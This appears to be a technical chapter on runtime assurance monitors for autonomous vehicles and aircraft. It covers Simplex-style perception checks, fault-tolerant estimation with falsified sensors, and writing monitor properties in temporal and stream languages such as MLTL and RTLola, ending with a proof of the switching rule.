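Perception Simplex is a monitor built around this detector. It compares the lidar detections with the network's. If the network's output has no adequate match for an obstacle that the vehicle could hit, the monitor brakes. A match is inadequate if it places the obstacle too far away, so a network that reports 80 metres for an obstacle at 30 metres would fail the comparison.

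The detector's range also sets a speed limit. Let D be the distance within which the detector is sure to detect any obstacle tall enough to matter, minus a safety margin. With deceleration a and total delay L, the vehicle can stop in time if its speed stays below

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

With the example vehicle's deceleration of 8 metres per second squared and delay of a quarter of a second, D = 30 metres gives a speed limit of exactly 20 metres per second. Bansal and colleagues simulated a car with a 32-beam lidar, slightly weaker brakes and almost no delay, and obtained a limit of 17.7 metres per second for an obstacle as tall as the back of a sedan. This corresponds to a guaranteed range of about 21 metres, although the lidar's nominal range was 100 metres. The 64-beam lidar can detect an obstacle half a metre tall anywhere within its 75-metre range, which would allow the example vehicle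 to drive at nearly 33 metres per second.

The team also checked the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes that Waymo's vehicles recorded. These contained 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk and were far enough away for the guarantee to apply. An automatic comparison flagged 163 of them as possibly missed. The researchers inspected these by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels in the dataset and 10 to the algorithm splitting one vehicle into two boxes, so they found no missed obstacles. They were judging their own detector, but the result agrees with the geometry. They then deleted obstacles from the network's output in simulation. Below the speed limit, the vehicle did as well as one that braked fully from the start.

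So a monitor can have its own perception without repeating the network's job, at least for this one fault. The analysis covers the step that separates obstacles from road, but not the later steps that group points and suppress false detections, which could in principle discard a real obstacle. Bansal and colleagues also describe a deer jumping in front of the vehicle. If the network misses the deer, the monitor brakes. Once the network detects it, the monitor releases the brakes, even if the vehicle then hits the deer, because hitting the deer may be better than hitting another car and the monitor cannot judge which is better.

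### Admitting some of the network's outputs

The lidar detector provides no lane information, so a vehicle under Perception Simplex may make an emergency stop for a car parked in the next lane. The network does detect lanes, but certification standards normally prevent the monitor from using such unverified outputs. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) examines when the monitor can use them without losing its guarantee.

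A graph of the driving software has a node for each function, such as lane detection or planning. An arrow from one function to another means that a fault in the first can cause a fault in the second, with some probability. Whether the monitor may trust an output depends on where that output lies in the graph relative to the network's obstacle detector, which is the function the monitor checks.

Lane detection is an example of an independent output, because no chain of arrows leads from it to the obstacle detector or back. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault makes the vehicle's plan faulty, and f₂ the probability that an obstacle detection fault does. If the monitor uses lane data, let f₃ be the probability that a lane fault also corrupts the monitor. The probability of a faulty plan is then as follows.

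| Faulty network outputs | No monitor | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles only | f₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Lanes only | f₁ | f₁ | f₁ |
| Both | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | f₁ | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ |

Perception Simplex guarantees a zero probability of a faulty plan only when the obstacle output alone is faulty, and Synergistic Simplex keeps that guarantee. Synergistic Simplex does worse than Perception Simplex when both outputs are faulty, because the lane fault may stop its monitor from correcting the obstacle fault. With f₁ = 0.2 and f₂ = f₃ = 0.5, the probability of a faulty plan in that case is 0.6 without a monitor, 0.2 with Perception Simplex and 0.4 with Synergistic Simplex.

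Upstream outputs, such as the rain filter's, feed the obstacle detector. Under Perception Simplex, the monitor doesn't use the filter, so a filter fault that corrupts the detector can't reach the plan through the detector. If the monitor did use the filter, the probability of a faulty plan would rise from 0 to f₂f₄, where f₄ is the probability that the filter's fault corrupts the monitor. As with shared pre-processing, a single fault could then disable both the network and its check, so Bansal and colleagues prohibit the monitor from using upstream outputs.

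A downstream output is one that depends on the obstacle detector, such as the planned path. Feeding it to the monitor would create a loop in the graph. The paper excludes such outputs because its model covers one cycle and has no loops, and it leaves open whether using them can be safe. This matters in practice because Perception Simplex tests for collision risk by following the vehicle along its planned path, which seems to be a downstream output.

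Synergistic Simplex also sends information from the monitor to the planner. When the monitor detects a missed obstacle, it can send the obstacle's position and request a new plan. It accepts the new plan only if the plan passes the same safety check, and otherwise brakes. This link adds no route for faults into the monitor, as long as the check never passes an unsafe plan and the request leaves enough time to brake.

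### What the tests cover

Bansal and colleagues tested the lane link in the driving simulator CARLA, with 10 runs per configuration. They recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, as if the network had failed to detect it. When the obstacle was in the vehicle's own lane, the vehicle collided with it in every run without a monitor. Both monitors prevented every collision by stopping the vehicle, which ended the run.

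In the other experiment, the obstacle stood in the neighbouring lane. Perception Simplex completed the route in 1 of 10 runs. Synergistic Simplex, which responds to obstacles in adjacent lanes only by releasing the throttle, completed it in 7 of 10. If the two had the same underlying completion rate, a gap this large would arise about 2% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. There were no collisions with or without a monitor, since the obstacle was not in the way, so the experiment provides evidence about unnecessary braking but not about safety.

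The team had to test the replanning link in a different simulator, nuPlan, because the network in the CARLA tests can't accept outside constraints. The vehicle completed 29 of 39 routes with an obstacle in its lane. This shows that replanning can work when the planner starts a lane change early enough. But the paper compares the result only with the CARLA runs, not with the same planner without the link, so it is hard to tell how many of the 29 completions were due to the link.

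Synergistic Simplex does worse than its predecessor only when a lane fault coincides with a missed obstacle in the vehicle's own lane. The experiments excluded this combination by assuming correct lane detection. Bansal and colleagues defend the assumption by comparing lane detection to the brakes, which every such monitor assumes will work. They also argue that a vehicle with faulty lane detection is in danger anyway.

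The comparison with brakes seems weak, because engineers have strong evidence that brakes work, but the lane detector is a neural network. The other argument holds for long-lasting faults, since a vehicle that follows the wrong lane lines for several seconds may well leave its lane. A half-second error, however, might barely move the vehicle sideways. It would do little harm under Perception Simplex, but under Synergistic Simplex it could cancel the brakes when they were needed.

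It is also doubtful that the lane and obstacle outputs fail independently, since both came from TransFuser++, a single end-to-end network. The paper's definition of independence requires only that neither output feeds the other, so it allows both to depend on the same earlier layers. A fault in those layers could shift the lane lines and hide the obstacle in the same image. If the monitor uses the lane lines, the fault can also reach the monitor, as in the prohibited upstream case.

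The formal guarantee still holds despite this objection, because it covers only cases where obstacle detection alone is faulty. But the guarantee is less useful if the obstacle and lane outputs are often wrong together. Suppose each output is wrong in 1% of images. If the errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.01% of images. If half of each output's errors come from shared layers, both are wrong in about 0.5%, or about 50 times as often. Designers could measure this joint rate, but the paper does not report it. They could also take the lanes from a separately trained network or a map. That would remove the shared layers, but a snow-covered road might still cause errors in both outputs.

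The lidar detector's guarantee also assumes that obstacles are stationary or moving away, and that the sensors work correctly. The example vehicle needs 2.75 seconds and 30 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. A car approaching at the same speed covers another 55 metres in that time, so the detector would need a range of 85 metres, more than the 64-beam lidar has. TransFuser++ also uses lidar data, so a lidar failure could affect the network and the monitor together.

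### Why reported confidence may tighten a check but not waive it

Many networks report how uncertain they are, but the reported uncertainty can be low even when the network is wrong, especially on inputs unlike its training data. Fenn and colleagues raise this problem with a design for road vehicles that replaces a network's estimate with a safe worst-case value whenever the reported uncertainty exceeds a threshold. For example, if a network that estimates tyre grip is uncertain, the monitor assumes the road is icy. But if the network reports a dry road with low uncertainty when the road is icy, the monitor uses the dry-road value and the vehicle brakes too late.

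Some versions of the design also accept more uncertainty when the situation looks less risky. Fenn and colleagues object that this gives up margins that aviation's fail-safe principles reserve for conditions nobody foresaw. This approach is also circular, because judging the risk can itself be a perception problem.

Wan and colleagues give a rule for when a monitor can safely use the network's signals. The monitor first certifies a set of actions without relying on the network. It may then remove actions from this set based on the network's output, since every action that remains was already certified. But if high confidence lets an action skip certification, a network that always reports high confidence can make the monitor allow any action, so no useful bound on the monitor's risk holds for every possible network.

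In the vehicle, the monitor could set the safety margin to the larger of a fixed value m₀ and cσ, where σ is the uncertainty the network reports and c is a constant. A poorly calibrated network could then cause extra braking but could not reduce the margin below m₀. A margin of cσ alone has no such minimum and shrinks towards zero as the network becomes more confident. A designer who wants to use cσ alone needs separate evidence about the network's errors, which a later section on perception networks discusses.

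By the same rule, the lane link in Synergistic Simplex is a waiver. The monitor uses the network's lane data to decide when it can release the throttle instead of braking fully, so its soundness depends on the network. This may be reasonable, given how often Perception Simplex stopped unnecessarily. But it loses part of the appeal of runtime assurance, because developers who retrain the network must also renew the evidence for its lane detection.

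### How many sensors can be wrong

Independent sensors can fail too. A radar can drift out of calibration, a wheel sensor can stick, and someone may falsify a reading. Designers can calculate the risk from random noise because it has a distribution, but deliberate falsification has none. Al-Eryani adds that authentication doesn't solve the problem, because it establishes a reading's source and not its truth.

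The standard protection is redundancy, and control theory specifies how much a system needs. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) defines a system as k-sparse observable if it remains observable after any k sensors are removed. Without noise, a monitor can recover the exact state despite up to q arbitrarily wrong sensors if and only if the system is 2q-sparse observable. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (2012) gives an equivalent condition, that any difference between two states must show up on more than 2q sensors.

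Suppose three sensors each measure the distance to the obstacle, and at most one of them is wrong. They read 30, 30 and 80 metres. A true distance of 80 metres would mean that two sensors were wrong, so the distance must be 30 metres. The monitor needs no advance information about which sensor might fail. Removing any two of the three sensors leaves one that still measures the distance, so by the definition the system is 2-sparse observable and tolerates q = 1.

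The factor of two arises because the monitor has to rule out every alternative explanation. Suppose two different distances both fit the readings, each after discounting at most q sensors. Together they discount at most 2q sensors, and the remaining sensors match both distances. If the remaining sensors always determine the distance, this is impossible, so only one distance fits. If there are only two sensors and they read 30 and 80, either reading is consistent once the other is discounted, and the monitor can't tell which is correct. The survey *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) notes that recovery is impossible when more than half the sensors are under attack, and the two-sensor case shows that exactly half is also too many.

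Fault tolerance depends on what the sensors measure as well as how many there are. In a set of one radar and two wheel-speed sensors, only the radar measures distance, so the set tolerates no radar fault. The theory also does not provide q, the number of faulty sensors to be tolerated. Three identical lidars satisfy the condition for one fault, but fog may affect all three at once. The basic results assume that the same sensors remain faulty throughout the period that the monitor analyses.

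Al-Eryani applied this condition to runtime assurance. The monitor needs only the quantities that decide safety, so the condition becomes a form of functional observability that must hold after any 2q channels are removed. Narrowing the safety condition, which helped in the six-cell mobile network described earlier, also helped in most of the 32 network layouts that Al-Eryani examined. Protecting only the total load raised the tolerance in 78% of the layouts, and protecting only a single cell raised it in 56%. Neither change helped in chain networks.

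Knowing which channels to trust can help a monitor more than adding untrusted ones. The six-cell model has six channels based on reports from phones, which outsiders can influence, and some counters inside the base station, which they can't falsify. With two trusted counters, the monitor tolerated one falsified channel. With three, the counters alone determined the state, so all six phone-based channels could be wrong at once. A monitor that treated the same nine channels alike tolerated only two falsified ones. The monitor also tolerated more falsified channels when a pair of counters was in neighbouring cells (two) than when the pair was on opposite sides (one), though Al-Eryani warns that another network could reverse this.

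These numbers depend on an accurate model. When Al-Eryani estimated the network model from data, an error of about 0.14% raised the calculated tolerance from one channel to three. The estimated model contained tiny differences between states that the exact model lacked, and the test counted them as observable. Real noise would hide such differences. Designers should therefore require a minimum signal strength and report it with the tolerance. With a suitable minimum, the estimated model gave the correct tolerance of one channel.

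### Acting on one estimate or on every consistent state

If more sensors may be wrong than the condition allows, several states can fit the readings. Suppose the vehicle has only a radar and a lidar, either of which may be wrong, and they read 30 and 80 metres. A monitor that uses a single estimate might choose 80 metres or average the two to get 55. Either way, it would leave the speed controller in charge, and if the obstacle were at 30 metres, the vehicle would hit it.

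A set-valued monitor keeps both distances and switches if either is too short for the vehicle to stop. It brakes here because the vehicle needs 30 metres. If the readings had been 60 and 80 metres, it would have let the vehicle continue without needing to find out which sensor was right, because both distances leave enough room. A stricter monitor that switches whenever its sensors disagree would have braked in that case too.

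Al-Eryani compared such monitors in a noise-free simulation with more falsified channels than the tolerance allowed. The safe limit was a load deviation of 1.

| Monitor | Largest deviation | Switched to fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Uses one consistent state, chosen in the worst way | 52.9 | never |
| Uses a least-squares estimate from all channels | 0.77 | step 14 |
| Switches as soon as the consistent states disagree | 0.23 | step 5 |
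| Switches when any consistent state leaves the trigger set | 0.58 | step 13 |
| Same, but without updating the states to the present | 18.5 | step 18 |

The set-valued monitor kept the system safe and let the primary component run eight steps longer than the monitor that switched at the first disagreement. The least-squares monitor also kept the system within the limit in this run, but it is not guaranteed to. The mistake in the last case is easy to make, because a monitor that analyses several past readings obtains the states that were possible at the time of the first reading. It must then calculate how each of those states could have developed since.

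As with the candidate states in the previous section, the set-valued monitor is safe as long as the set contains the true state, even when the sensors do not meet the sparse-observability condition. The assumed limit on the noise must be valid, or the monitor may exclude the true state.

What the monitor loses without enough good sensors is the ability to leave the primary component in control. Suppose the designer wants no interventions while the safety-relevant deviation is at most τ₀, and the monitor switches at τ. Al-Eryani proves that the monitor can meet this aim exactly when

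γ ≥ 2v/(τ − τ₀),

where v is the limit on the total noise in the readings that the monitor analyses. The quantity γ measures how strongly a safety-relevant difference between two states shows up in the readings after the removal of the worst 2q channels. The consistent states can differ by up to 2v/γ, so the condition requires this spread to fit between τ₀ and τ. If γ is zero, the spread has no limit and the monitor may keep the system in fallback permanently.

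A monitor can also correct a command instead of replacing it. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) shows how to calculate every state a linear system could be in when the sensors do not determine a unique one, and builds a safety filter on that set. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) describes a filter that chooses the command closest to the requested one, subject to a safety condition that must hold for every plausible state. The condition limits how quickly the system may use up its safety margin. The vehicle might then brake gently when the nearest plausible obstacle is still some way off, and harder as it gets closer.

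None of these monitors can prevent unnecessary interventions when too many sensors are wrong. Al-Eryani concedes that an attacker who can push the system to the trigger threshold can force a switch at will. An unnecessary stop only wastes time on a fenced test track, but on a motorway with traffic close behind, full braking from 20 metres per second may cause a collision. A set-valued monitor will make unnecessary stops more often than one that trusts a single correct sensor.

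## Writing the properties the monitor checks

So far, the vehicle's monitor has mainly compared the distance to the obstacle with the distance the vehicle needs to stop. That comparison is a property, a condition on the monitor's signals that should hold while the system runs. A real monitor usually checks many properties, and an engineer has to write each one precisely enough for a computer to evaluate it. Even with a perfect radar, a monitor will miss the network's 50-metre error if nobody wrote a property that compares the two distances.

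### Five levels of checks

Schirmer and colleagues sort the properties of autonomous aircraft into five levels. The lowest three adapt the terms item, system and aircraft from aviation's development guidelines, and the other two concern the mission and the wider operation. The last column of the table below adds a counterpart for the vehicle.

| Level | What it checks | Aircraft | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
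| Item | A single element | The lidar produces a value every second | The network reports a distance between 0 and 200 metres, ten times a second |
| System | Several related items | The perception software tracks a landing site for three seconds before counting it as an alternative | The network and the radar agree to within 8 metres |
| Aircraft | Outputs of several systems | The altimeter shows a climb after a climb command | The wheel sensors show slowing after a brake command |
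| Mission | Progress towards the goal | The aircraft reaches waypoint A, then B, then G | The remaining charge is enough to reach the destination |
| Operation | Limits on where and how to operate | The aircraft stays inside a geofence, a virtual boundary | The vehicle stays on roads where it has permission to drive |

The constant error passes the item-level check, because 80 metres is an ordinary reading and arrives on time. The monitor can detect the error only at the system level, by comparing the reading with the radar's. A landing-site detector that finds a site in one image and loses it in the next also produces outputs that are each valid on their own, so the monitor has to compare outputs across several images.

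Other faults can be detected only at a still higher level. If a network flies the aircraft directly, each command can be within limits while the aircraft fails to climb, so a check has to combine the command with the altimeter reading. A learned planner could fly every leg safely but visit B before A, which is a fault only if the mission requires A first. Another planner might complete its mission but cross a field where the aircraft may not fly.

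High-level checks catch faults whatever the cause, but they tend to catch them late and give little indication of the source. By the time an aircraft reaches its geofence, the fault may be minutes old and could lie in the planner or the position estimate. This is a good reason to keep the low-level checks too.

Properties at the operation level can also form part of the safety case. Schirmer and colleagues describe a drone that fails and falls to the ground about once every thousand hours. Although the aircraft is unsafe, flying it may be safe if it stays over unpopulated areas. The geofence check then protects people even though the fault remains.

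### Temporal properties

Many properties concern order or timing. Linear temporal logic (LTL) extends ordinary true-or-false logic to sequences of steps. In LTL, □p means that p holds at every step from now on, and ♢p means that p holds now or at some later step. The formula p U q, read "p until q", means that q holds at some step and p holds at every step before it. Schirmer and colleagues write the waypoint mission as

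(¬B U A) ∧ (¬G U B).

The formula forbids the aircraft from reaching B before A, or G before B. It also requires the aircraft to reach A and B, because "until" requires its right-hand side to come true. But it doesn't require the aircraft to reach G, the mission's goal, so an aircraft that visits A and B and then flies home satisfies the formula. Adding "∧ ♢G" corrects this.

LTL's "eventually" has no deadline. Mission-time linear temporal logic (MLTL) adds one by giving the operators time bounds in whole steps. For a NASA test aircraft, the rule that it must reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of a takeoff command becomes

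□(cmd = takeoff → ♢[0,40] alt ≥ 600),

where the arrow means "if … then" and each step lasts a second. Strictly, MLTL bounds every operator, so the outer □ covers the length of the mission.

The bound also determines how long a verdict can take. *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL* (2026) uses the term "horizon" for the number of steps a formula needs for a verdict. If the aircraft never climbs, the monitor reports the violation 40 seconds after the command. If a property allows the vehicle's brakes one second to take effect, the monitor would detect a brake failure only after the vehicle had travelled up to 20 metres, so the designer has to include that second in the safety margin.

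R2U2 is a monitoring tool that NASA has used. Under the definitions in its documentation, *Mission-time Linear Temporal Logic*, "eventually" is false if a recording stops before the event occurs. An engineer who replays a log that ends 20 seconds after takeoff may therefore find a violation even though the aircraft still had 20 seconds left to meet the requirement.

### Statistical properties

Temporal logic takes statements such as "alt ≥ 600" as true or false at each step, and other software has to calculate them. This is awkward when the calculation is most of the property, as in the requirement that an aircraft's average altitude over one second change by at most five metres from one second to the next. Stream languages include the arithmetic. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring*, teach one called RTLola, in which equations turn streams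 of sensor readings into new streams, and triggers raise alarms. In the tutorial's syntax, two checks for the vehicle might look like this:

```
input distance : Float
input speed : Float
output v @distance := speed.hold(or: 40.0)
output needed := 0.25 * v + v * v / 16.0
trigger distance < needed "Brake now"
trigger @1Hz distance.aggregate(over: 1s, using: count) < 8 "Too few distances"
```

The stream `needed` is the stopping distance from the earlier sections, without the margin that a real trigger would add.

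RTLola normally evaluates an equation only when all the inputs it uses arrive at the same instant. Without `hold`, the monitor might never evaluate the brake trigger if the wheel sensor and the network send their values at slightly different times. `hold` makes the monitor use the latest speed it has. The monitor also needs a default speed to use before the first one arrives. A default of 40 metres per second is a cautious choice because it makes the stopping distance 110 metres, whereas a default of zero would make the stopping distance zero and prevent braking.

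The last line counts readings once a second, even when none arrive. Baumeister and colleagues explain that a monitor driven only by its inputs can't detect a frozen system, because the monitor freezes too. The vehicle would need the same check on its speed readings, since `hold` keeps returning the last value after the wheel sensor has failed.

### Parametrized and spatial properties

Schirmer and colleagues call a property parametrized if it applies to a number of objects that the engineer can't know in advance. The tutorial's main example is a drone that must watch every aircraft nearby. The engineer writes one template for "this aircraft has been getting closer for five seconds and is now near", and the monitor creates a copy for each new aircraft identifier. It deletes the copy once that aircraft has sent no position for ten seconds. Another example gives each new waypoint its own deadline.

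*A Logic for Monitoring Dynamic Networks of Spatially-distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (Nenzi, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) develops Spatio-Temporal Reach and Escape Logic (STREL) for spatial properties, which concern what lies within reach. STREL represents space as a graph whose nodes are objects or places and whose edges carry quantities such as distance. Its *reach* operator requires a path to a node with some property, and its *escape* operator requires a path that leads far enough away and meets a condition all along it. *Monitoring Spatially Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems with Alternating Finite Automata* (2025) derives further operators from these two, including one for being surrounded by a certain kind of region.

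The requirement that an emergency landing site always lie within one kilometre becomes

□ somewhere[0,1000] (node = emergency_landing_site),

with distances in metres. Schirmer and colleagues print this formula with 200 in place of 1,000, although their requirement is one kilometre. A monitor built from the printed version would raise an alarm whenever the nearest site was between 200 metres and one kilometre away. The edges need not be physical distances. If the monitor counts each link in a communication network as one, the same operators can check that the ground station is directly connected to the aircraft's mission manager.

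### One property worked through

Schirmer and colleagues use one property to compare formal languages with ordinary code. After a command to climb, the altitude must rise over three altimeter readings within one second. Let "rising" mean that the latest reading is higher than the one before it, which is higher than the one before that. With a reading every 0.2 seconds, the MLTL formula is

□(cmd > 0 → ♢[0,5] rising).

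Other software has to calculate "rising" for the MLTL monitor. In RTLola the calculation is part of the specification:

```
input cmd : Float
input alt : Float
output previous := alt.offset(by: -1).defaults(to: alt)
output rising := alt > previous && previous > alt.offset(by: -2).defaults(to: alt)
trigger
  spawn when cmd > 0.0
  eval @1s with "No climb within one second"
  close when rising
```

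The expression `offset(by: -1)` gives the previous reading. A climb command creates the trigger, which raises its alarm every second, starting one second later, unless a rise has removed it. In the following invented readings, the aircraft climbs after the first of two commands but not after the second.

| Time (s) | Climb command | Altitude (m) | Rising | MLTL and RTLola | Handwritten code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
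| 0.0 | yes | 100 | no | start waiting | starts timer |
| 0.2 | | 100 | no | | |
| 0.4 | | 101 | no | | |
| 0.6 | | 102 | yes | first command obeyed | |
| 0.8 | yes | 102 | no | start waiting | ignores command |
| 1.0 | | 102 | no | | **alarm** |
| 1.2 to 1.6 | | 102 | no | | |
| 1.8 | | 102 | no | **alarm** | |

The last column traces the handwritten monitor that Schirmer and colleagues print for comparison. It takes 41 lines of pseudocode, while their RTLola version takes six. The handwritten monitor uses a variable to record whether the altitude is rising and starts a timer that checks the variable after one second. But it overwrites the variable at every reading, so by the time the timer expires at 1.0 seconds, it has lost the rise at 0.6 seconds and raises a false alarm. It also ignores new commands while the timer is running, so it misses the alarm due at 1.8 seconds.

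Keeping the variable true once a rise has occurred removes the false alarm. But the program still ignores the second command, so it now misses an alarm it should raise, which is more dangerous than raising a false one.

The comparison supports the authors' claim that timers and parallel threads are easy to get wrong, although they wrote the pseudocode as an illustration and a careful programmer could do better. The same mistake is possible in a formal language. The RTLola tutorial includes a pattern for deadlines that checks a condition once, a fixed time after an event. An engineer who copied it unchanged and used "rising" as the condition would get a false alarm at 1.0 seconds and no alarm at 1.8, as in the handwritten version.

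In all the versions, an aircraft that is already climbing satisfies the property immediately, even if it ignores the command. A level aircraft may also satisfy it because of noise. If the errors in successive readings are independent, any three readings have a one in six chance of being in rising order. Six such groups end within the second, and the probability that at least one of them rises is about two in three. The monitor would therefore miss most cases in which a level aircraft ignored the command. Requiring a minimum gain in altitude since the command, larger than the noise, would improve safety more than changing the language.

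### Properties that no run can decide

Some correctly written properties are useless for monitoring. For example, the LTL formula □♢frame means that at every moment, another camera frame will eventually arrive. No finite observation can show whether this holds, because frames that have stopped might resume and frames that are arriving might stop.

Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, explains the standard terms for what a monitor can conclude from the observed start of a run. The start is good if every continuation satisfies the property, and bad if every continuation violates it. It is ugly if the monitor will never reach a verdict, whatever happens next. A property is monitorable if no possible start is ugly. Every start is ugly for □♢frame, so that property is not monitorable.

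This definition of monitorability is too weak for runtime assurance. "The aircraft eventually lands" is monitorable because a landing proves it true, but the monitor can never report a violation. A safety monitor needs properties for which every violation becomes certain after finitely many steps. Logicians call these safety properties.

Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, give a simple test that covers MLTL. The engineer rewrites the formula using only "and", "not" and "until", then counts the negations in front of each "until" that has no time bound. If every count is odd, there is a monitor that detects all violations. Since ♢p is short for "true until p" and □p is short for ¬♢¬p, the climb property becomes

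¬(true U (cmd ∧ ¬(true U[0,5] rising))).

The outer "until" has one negation in front of it and the inner one has a bound, so the property passes. Without the bound, the two negations in front of the inner "until" would make the property fail the test. It should fail in that case, because a monitor can't determine whether every command is eventually followed by a climb. Even with the bound, the monitor can never establish that the property is permanently satisfied while further commands are possible, but it only has to detect when to switch.

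These results treat the system as a black box that might do anything next. Bollig shows that knowledge of the system can make more properties monitorable. For example, if engineers know that a camera never restarts after an overheating shutdown, a shutdown message is enough to show that □♢frame is violated.

### How much the monitor must remember

An onboard monitor has a fixed amount of memory, and if it ran out in flight, the trusted part of the system would fail. For properties that look back a fixed number of readings, RTLola's tools calculate in advance how much memory the monitor needs, based on the furthest back the specification looks in each stream. The climb specification looks back two altitude readings, so the monitor stores two.

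Time windows are harder to handle because a window of fixed duration can contain any number of readings if the sensor's rate is unknown. *Real-time Stream-based Monitoring* (Faymonville, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2017), which introduced RTLola, points out this problem and solves it by calculating the result at a fixed rate and summarizing the readings that arrive in between.

*FPGA Stream-Monitoring of Real-time Properties* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020) works through an example in which a monitor calculates the average speed over three seconds, once a second. For each second, the monitor keeps a pair of numbers, the sum of the readings and how many there were. Readings of 10.0 and 10.1 arrive in the first second, none in the second and 9.9 in the third. The pairs are (20.1, 2), (0, 0) and (9.9, 1), which add up to (30.0, 3), so the average is 10.0. A thousand readings per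 second would still need only three pairs. Sums, counts, minimums and maximums work in the same way.

A monitor can't combine the medians of separate time periods into an overall median the way it combines sums. Suppose the readings in one second are 1, 2 and 9, and those in the next are 3, 3 and 3. The two medians are 2 and 3, and the median of all six readings is 3. If the first three readings had been 2, 2 and 2, the separate medians would have been the same, but the overall median would have been 2.5. The monitor therefore generally has to keep every reading to compute the overall median.

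Schirmer and colleagues conclude that onboard monitors should avoid medians over time windows. This seems too strict when the sensor has a maximum rate. At ten readings per second, a one-second window holds about ten values, which are easy to store. The designer then has to make sure a faulty sensor can't exceed that rate, perhaps by having the input manager drop extra readings.

Deadlines can cause a similar problem. For the climb property, the monitor needs to store only the oldest waiting command, because a single rise satisfies all the waiting commands. If the rise instead had to come between one and two seconds after each command, the same rise could be too early for one command and in time for another, so the monitor would have to store each command separately. Amara and colleagues note that a monitor with bounded memory can't check such properties in general, unless there is a limit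 on how often the events occur.

Parametrized properties have no memory bound by themselves, since every new object adds a copy of the template. The tutorial limits the growth by deleting copies for aircraft that have gone silent, but a crowded sky or a faulty identifier could still create too many. A designer who needs guaranteed bounds on memory has to set a maximum number of copies and decide what the monitor does at that limit. Switching to the recovery function would be the cautious choice.

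### The case against formal languages

Schirmer and colleagues favour formal languages but also list the main objections to them. No single language covers all four types of property. For example, MLTL needs outside software for arithmetic, and RTLola has no operators for paths through a graph. An engineer can combine several languages, but then needs evidence that every extra tool that produces part of the monitor works.

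A second objection is that the tools are mostly academic and keep changing. In RTLola, for example, the tutorial uses `distance.offset(by: -1).defaults(to: distance)` for the previous value of a stream, whereas *Extending RTLola with External Data Queries* (2026) uses `distance.last(or: distance)`. The change is small, but certified software may stay in service for decades.

Schirmer and colleagues knew of no industrial product in 2023. However, research tools have flown on real aircraft, as a later section describes. In *R2U2 Playground*, Aurandt, Rozier and Jones (2025) report interest from NASA and Collins Aerospace in their web tool for trying out MLTL specifications. Interest falls short of a supported product, so this objection has probably weakened but not disappeared.

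Generating the monitor automatically doesn't guarantee correct code either. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) cites bug reports for Copilot, a stream-based tool that generates monitors in C, including one in which the generated code accessed memory outside a buffer. Mathematical descriptions can contain errors too. *Formalizing MLTL Formula Progression in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) reports that researchers found and corrected several errors and gaps in the original source of an MLTL algorithm while producing a computer-checked version.

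The objection about training is serious because it undermines the claim that formal specifications are easier to read. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods, to judge whether specifications in signal temporal logic, a relative of MLTL, would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a simple game. On average, they judged 45% of the cases correctly. They also tended to accept what they were shown, so they did worse on invalid specifications than on valid ones, and for a safety monitor, accepting an invalid specification is the worse mistake.

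Individual formulas are also easy to misread. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an online tutor for LTL whose roughly 254 users got 23% of 2,261 questions wrong. The most common mistake was to assume an "always" that the formula did not contain. For example, □(obstacle → brake) requires braking only at the steps where the monitor detects an obstacle, so the vehicle could release the brakes whenever the detector flickers. A reader who makes this mistake may think the formula keeps the vehicle braking once an obstacle has appeared. The error rate may overstate the problem, because the tutor selects questions on each learner's weak points.

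Neither study tested people on ordinary code, so the results don't show that handwritten monitors are easier to check, and the errors in the 41-line program suggest that they may not be. Still, readability seems to be the weakest argument for formal languages. The better argument is that software can analyse a formal specification before deployment. It can calculate a memory bound, test whether a monitor can detect every violation, and reject an equation that uses a value before it exists.

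No such analysis can determine whether the engineer wrote the right requirement. Short tables of readings like the one above are a practical check, especially if they include runs that should fail. Reviewers tend to accept what they are shown, so it may also help to mix deliberately faulty specifications into a review and count how many they catch.

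## When to switch, and what to switch to

The RTLola specification in the previous section makes the vehicle brake when the distance to the obstacle falls below the stopping distance, with no margin. A margin that is too small lets the vehicle hit the obstacle with its brakes fully on, and one that is too large causes emergency stops for obstacles that the speed controller was about to handle.

### The switching rule

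As the first section explained, the trigger set T must stop short of the edge of the recoverable set R, because a switch takes time to have an effect. The longest wait, Δ, is one interval between checks plus all the delays before the recovery function takes effect.

Let Reach(x, t) be the set of states the system could be in t seconds after state x, given every possible command and every disturbance that the designer allows for. The monitor may leave the primary component in control at x if

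Reach(x, t) ⊆ S for every t from 0 to Δ, and Reach(x, Δ) ⊆ R.

The states that meet this condition form T.

By induction over the checks, this is enough for all time. The induction hypothesis is that if the monitor switches at a given check, the system will stay in S until the recovery function takes over, and will be in R at that moment.

The system starts in T, so the monitor leaves the primary component in control at the first check, and by the rule the claim is true at the second. Suppose the claim is true at some check. If the state is in T, the same reasoning shows that the claim is true at the next check. If the state is outside T, the monitor switches to the recovery function. By the claim, the system is in R when that function takes over, so by the definition of R it stays in S from then on. It also stays in R, so the claim remains true, and the monitor may return control once the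 state is back in T.

The proof holds for any primary component, provided that the monitor has the vehicle's true state, the delay never exceeds Δ, and the model covers everything the vehicle can do.

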